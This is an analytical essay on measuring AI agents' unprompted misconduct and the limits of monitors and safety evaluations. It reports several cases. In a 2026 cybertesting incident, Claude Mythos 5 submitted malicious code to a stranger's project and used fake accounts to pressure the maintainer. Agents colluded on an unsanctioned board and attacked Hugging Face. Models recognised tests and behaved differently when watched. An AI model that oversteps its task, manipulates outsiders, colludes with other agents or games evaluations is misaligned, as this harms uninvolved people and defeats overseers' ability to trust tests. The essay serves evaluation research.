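If AI agents complete a million runs a month and commit an offence in 1 of every 10,000, a monitor with 95% recall would miss five of the 100 offences. But if that recall was measured on attacks the agents were told to carry out, and the monitor catches only half of the offences they commit unprompted, it would miss 50.

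There is good reason to expect such a gap. A model that breaks rules to finish a task may be less likely to mention an attack in its written reasoning than a model ordered to attack, because the order tells the model that it is attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked unprompted, depending on the model. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of bad intent could therefore do much better in a test with ordered attacks than in real use. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how the evaluators produce the attacks.

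Refusing an order to attack is not evidence of good behaviour either, because a model that refused to play FraudBench's fraudster might still break a rule to finish a task.

UK AISI has unusually good evidence on unprompted misconduct from an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026 it challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK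 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it, because such summaries had contributed to the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

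| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The researchers chose scenarios that resembled the incident, so the 60% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in everyday work. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if those obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

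The roughly 300 attacks by Mythos 5 could also help test monitors, since nobody told the model to attack. But they all come from one model and at most 100 scenarios, so they are less useful than 300 attacks by 300 different offenders.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand offenders

Launderers differ in their histories, skills and fears, but copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set in training) and often the same instructions. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave is therefore likely to have the same effect on the others, and the copies may also overlook the same things.

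Suppose a developer runs n copies and records a 1 for each that misbehaves and a 0 for each that doesn't. If each result has variance σ² and any two results have correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent results, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of runs is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

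n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation r | Effective number for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more runs barely helps, because the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.1, a million runs give about as much information as ten independent ones.

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 copies of an agent one task a day, the same for every copy. On about 91% of days, the task tempts none of them into misconduct. On the other 9%, it tempts 109 of them on average. This gives an average of ten offenders a day, or 1% of the copies, and a correlation of 0.1 between copies. A developer who tests all 1,000 copies on a single day will most likely see no misconduct. If the developer treats the runs as independent, they will then calculate an upper limit of 0.3%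 for the misconduct rate, when the true rate is 1%.

The correlation also makes it harder to staff review in deployment. If the 1,000 copies were independent, between 4 and 17 would offend on almost any given day, and the developer could hire enough reviewers to handle them. With correlated copies, the reviewers would usually have nothing to do and would occasionally face more than a hundred cases at once.

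Running new scenarios provides more information than repeating the same ones. In UK AISI's test, most models had three or five runs in each of the 100 scenarios. If runs in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 and different scenarios are independent, five runs in one scenario count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent runs, and 500 runs count as about 167. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. The upper limit on its rate of attempts in such scenarios would be 1% if all the runs were independent, but 3% if the three runs in each scenario always had the same result.

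Even 100 scenarios may not be fully independent, because one automated process wrote them all and Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment in each. If that model tends to make a simulated website respond unrealistically, the flaw could affect every scenario.

### When the agents communicate

The copies considered so far have been alike but separate. The OpenAI agents described earlier were supposed to be separate too, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own isolated environment. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

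The agents also organised themselves. In a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that would produce information for the group but could have made them fail their own tasks. Testing agents in isolation can't reveal such behaviour.

Testing agents in isolation also can't show how many would join an attack started by others. A small rise in the number of others each agent draws in can greatly increase the total, as happens when laundering payments lead to further ones. If that number is above one on average, the attack can keep growing until there are no agents left to recruit. Isolated tests measure only how often an agent starts an attack by itself, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how far an attack would spread.

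One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to the investigation's account, which is quoted in a LessWrong discussion of it, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. So agents with similar training can behave differently, even under strong pressure from the group.

A monitor that reads one agent's transcript at a time is like a bank that sees only its own customers' payments. One agent's part in a joint project may look harmless, or make no sense, without the other agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but some of the communication was missing. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

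According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants incident investigations to establish whether different copies of a model colluded. Developers could look for collusion earlier by letting many agents communicate in one simulated environment and comparing them with the same number of isolated agents. Each group would count as one observation, however many agents it contained, so developers would need many groups to estimate how often collusion occurs.

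### Agents that recognise the test

Unlike a simulated launderer, which is a short program, an AI agent can notice that its environment is fake. Simulator artefacts help the monitor identify offenders in financial simulations, and in a test of AI agents they can also help the agents recognise that they are being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This could greatly reduce how much its good behaviour reveals about deployment. If a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, m₁ its misconduct rate in those runs and m₂ its rate in the others, the test measures

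m = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₂.

The misconduct rate when the model doesn't suspect a test, m₂, matters more in deployment, where the model would presumably suspect a test less often. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 300 independent runs. The 95% upper confidence limit for its overall misconduct rate is then 1%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 12 runs provide information about m₂, and the upper limit for m₂ is 22%.

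That calculation is a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and behave as it would have anyway. But the remaining 4% of runs may include some in which the model suspected a test without writing it down. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, but identified the task as one 45% of the time when they asked it afterwards about the task's purpose. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

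*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the same institute's related finding that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects the problem to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing what they have noticed.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that believes its target is fake may attack because it thinks nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% rate of attempted attacks may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people.

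But models sometimes say that real surroundings are fake, so such a statement is not a good enough reason to ignore the result. In the July incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model's reasoning showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

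These two effects complicate the comparison between older and newer Claude models. The share of runs with attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but the newer models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI can't tell how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

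Improved training and recognising the test can both lead a model to behave well, so more runs of the same test can't show which was responsible. A better experiment would vary how obvious the test is while keeping the temptation the same. If the model still behaved well in versions it rarely recognised as tests, improved training would be the more likely explanation. If its misconduct rate rose as the test became less obvious, the original result would not carry over to deployment.

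### Replaying a real incident

Developers can check a simulation against a real incident, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the July 2026 incident. They cut the transcript of the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, the model normally works from a summary of its earlier actions, so they gave it such a summary and let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model supplied realistic responses to its commands, with no connection to the internet.

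They also edited the summary to find out what would make the model stop. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was using the real internet. They tested nine levels, ranging from 0 to 16 edits, with 25 runs at each level. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, though the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question.

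Researchers can return an AI agent to the middle of an incident, change one fact and repeat the experiment 25 times, which a bank can't do with a launderer. This kind of replay can rule out explanations that a record of the incident can't. For example, the original summary used words such as "persona" for the maintainer, which might have misled the model. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the original wording was not necessary for the attack.

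The replay supports the claim that the simulated surroundings can produce the same kind of misconduct as the real ones. It is weaker evidence about how often misconduct occurs, because every run began when the model was already about to attack. The 100-scenario test started before that point, but its 60% rate can't be compared directly with the original evaluation's 21% (9 of 43 runs), because the tasks differed and the 21% covers any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, while the 60% covers only attempts to deliver malicious code.

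UK AISI could check the frequencies by simulating all 43 original runs from the beginning. Nine of those runs included unsanctioned actions, so a valid simulation should produce such actions in about a fifth of runs. The other 34 runs matter as much as the nine, because a simulation in which every agent attacks would reproduce any incident. The comparison would be rough, because even if the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 is consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

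A harder test would use incidents that the simulation's designers had not seen. The designers could build a simulation from the July incident, use it to predict which models would misbehave in a different setting, and compare the predictions with later incidents there. Developers would still learn little about misconduct that nobody notices, since they can replay only the incidents they have found. Replays also may not work with every model. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected a simulation too often.

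### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Developers also use tests and monitoring records to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. It claimed that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations, and that oversight controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considered most plausible. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

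*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

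METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models or the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

METR's distinction between a low risk and good evidence of safety affects how long a finding of low risk will hold. If the risk is low because a monitor reliably catches misconduct, it may stay low with the next model, as long as the monitor still works. But an argument that models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens as they become more capable. UK AISI's test suggests that this concern applies in practice, since Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it did not complete an attack.
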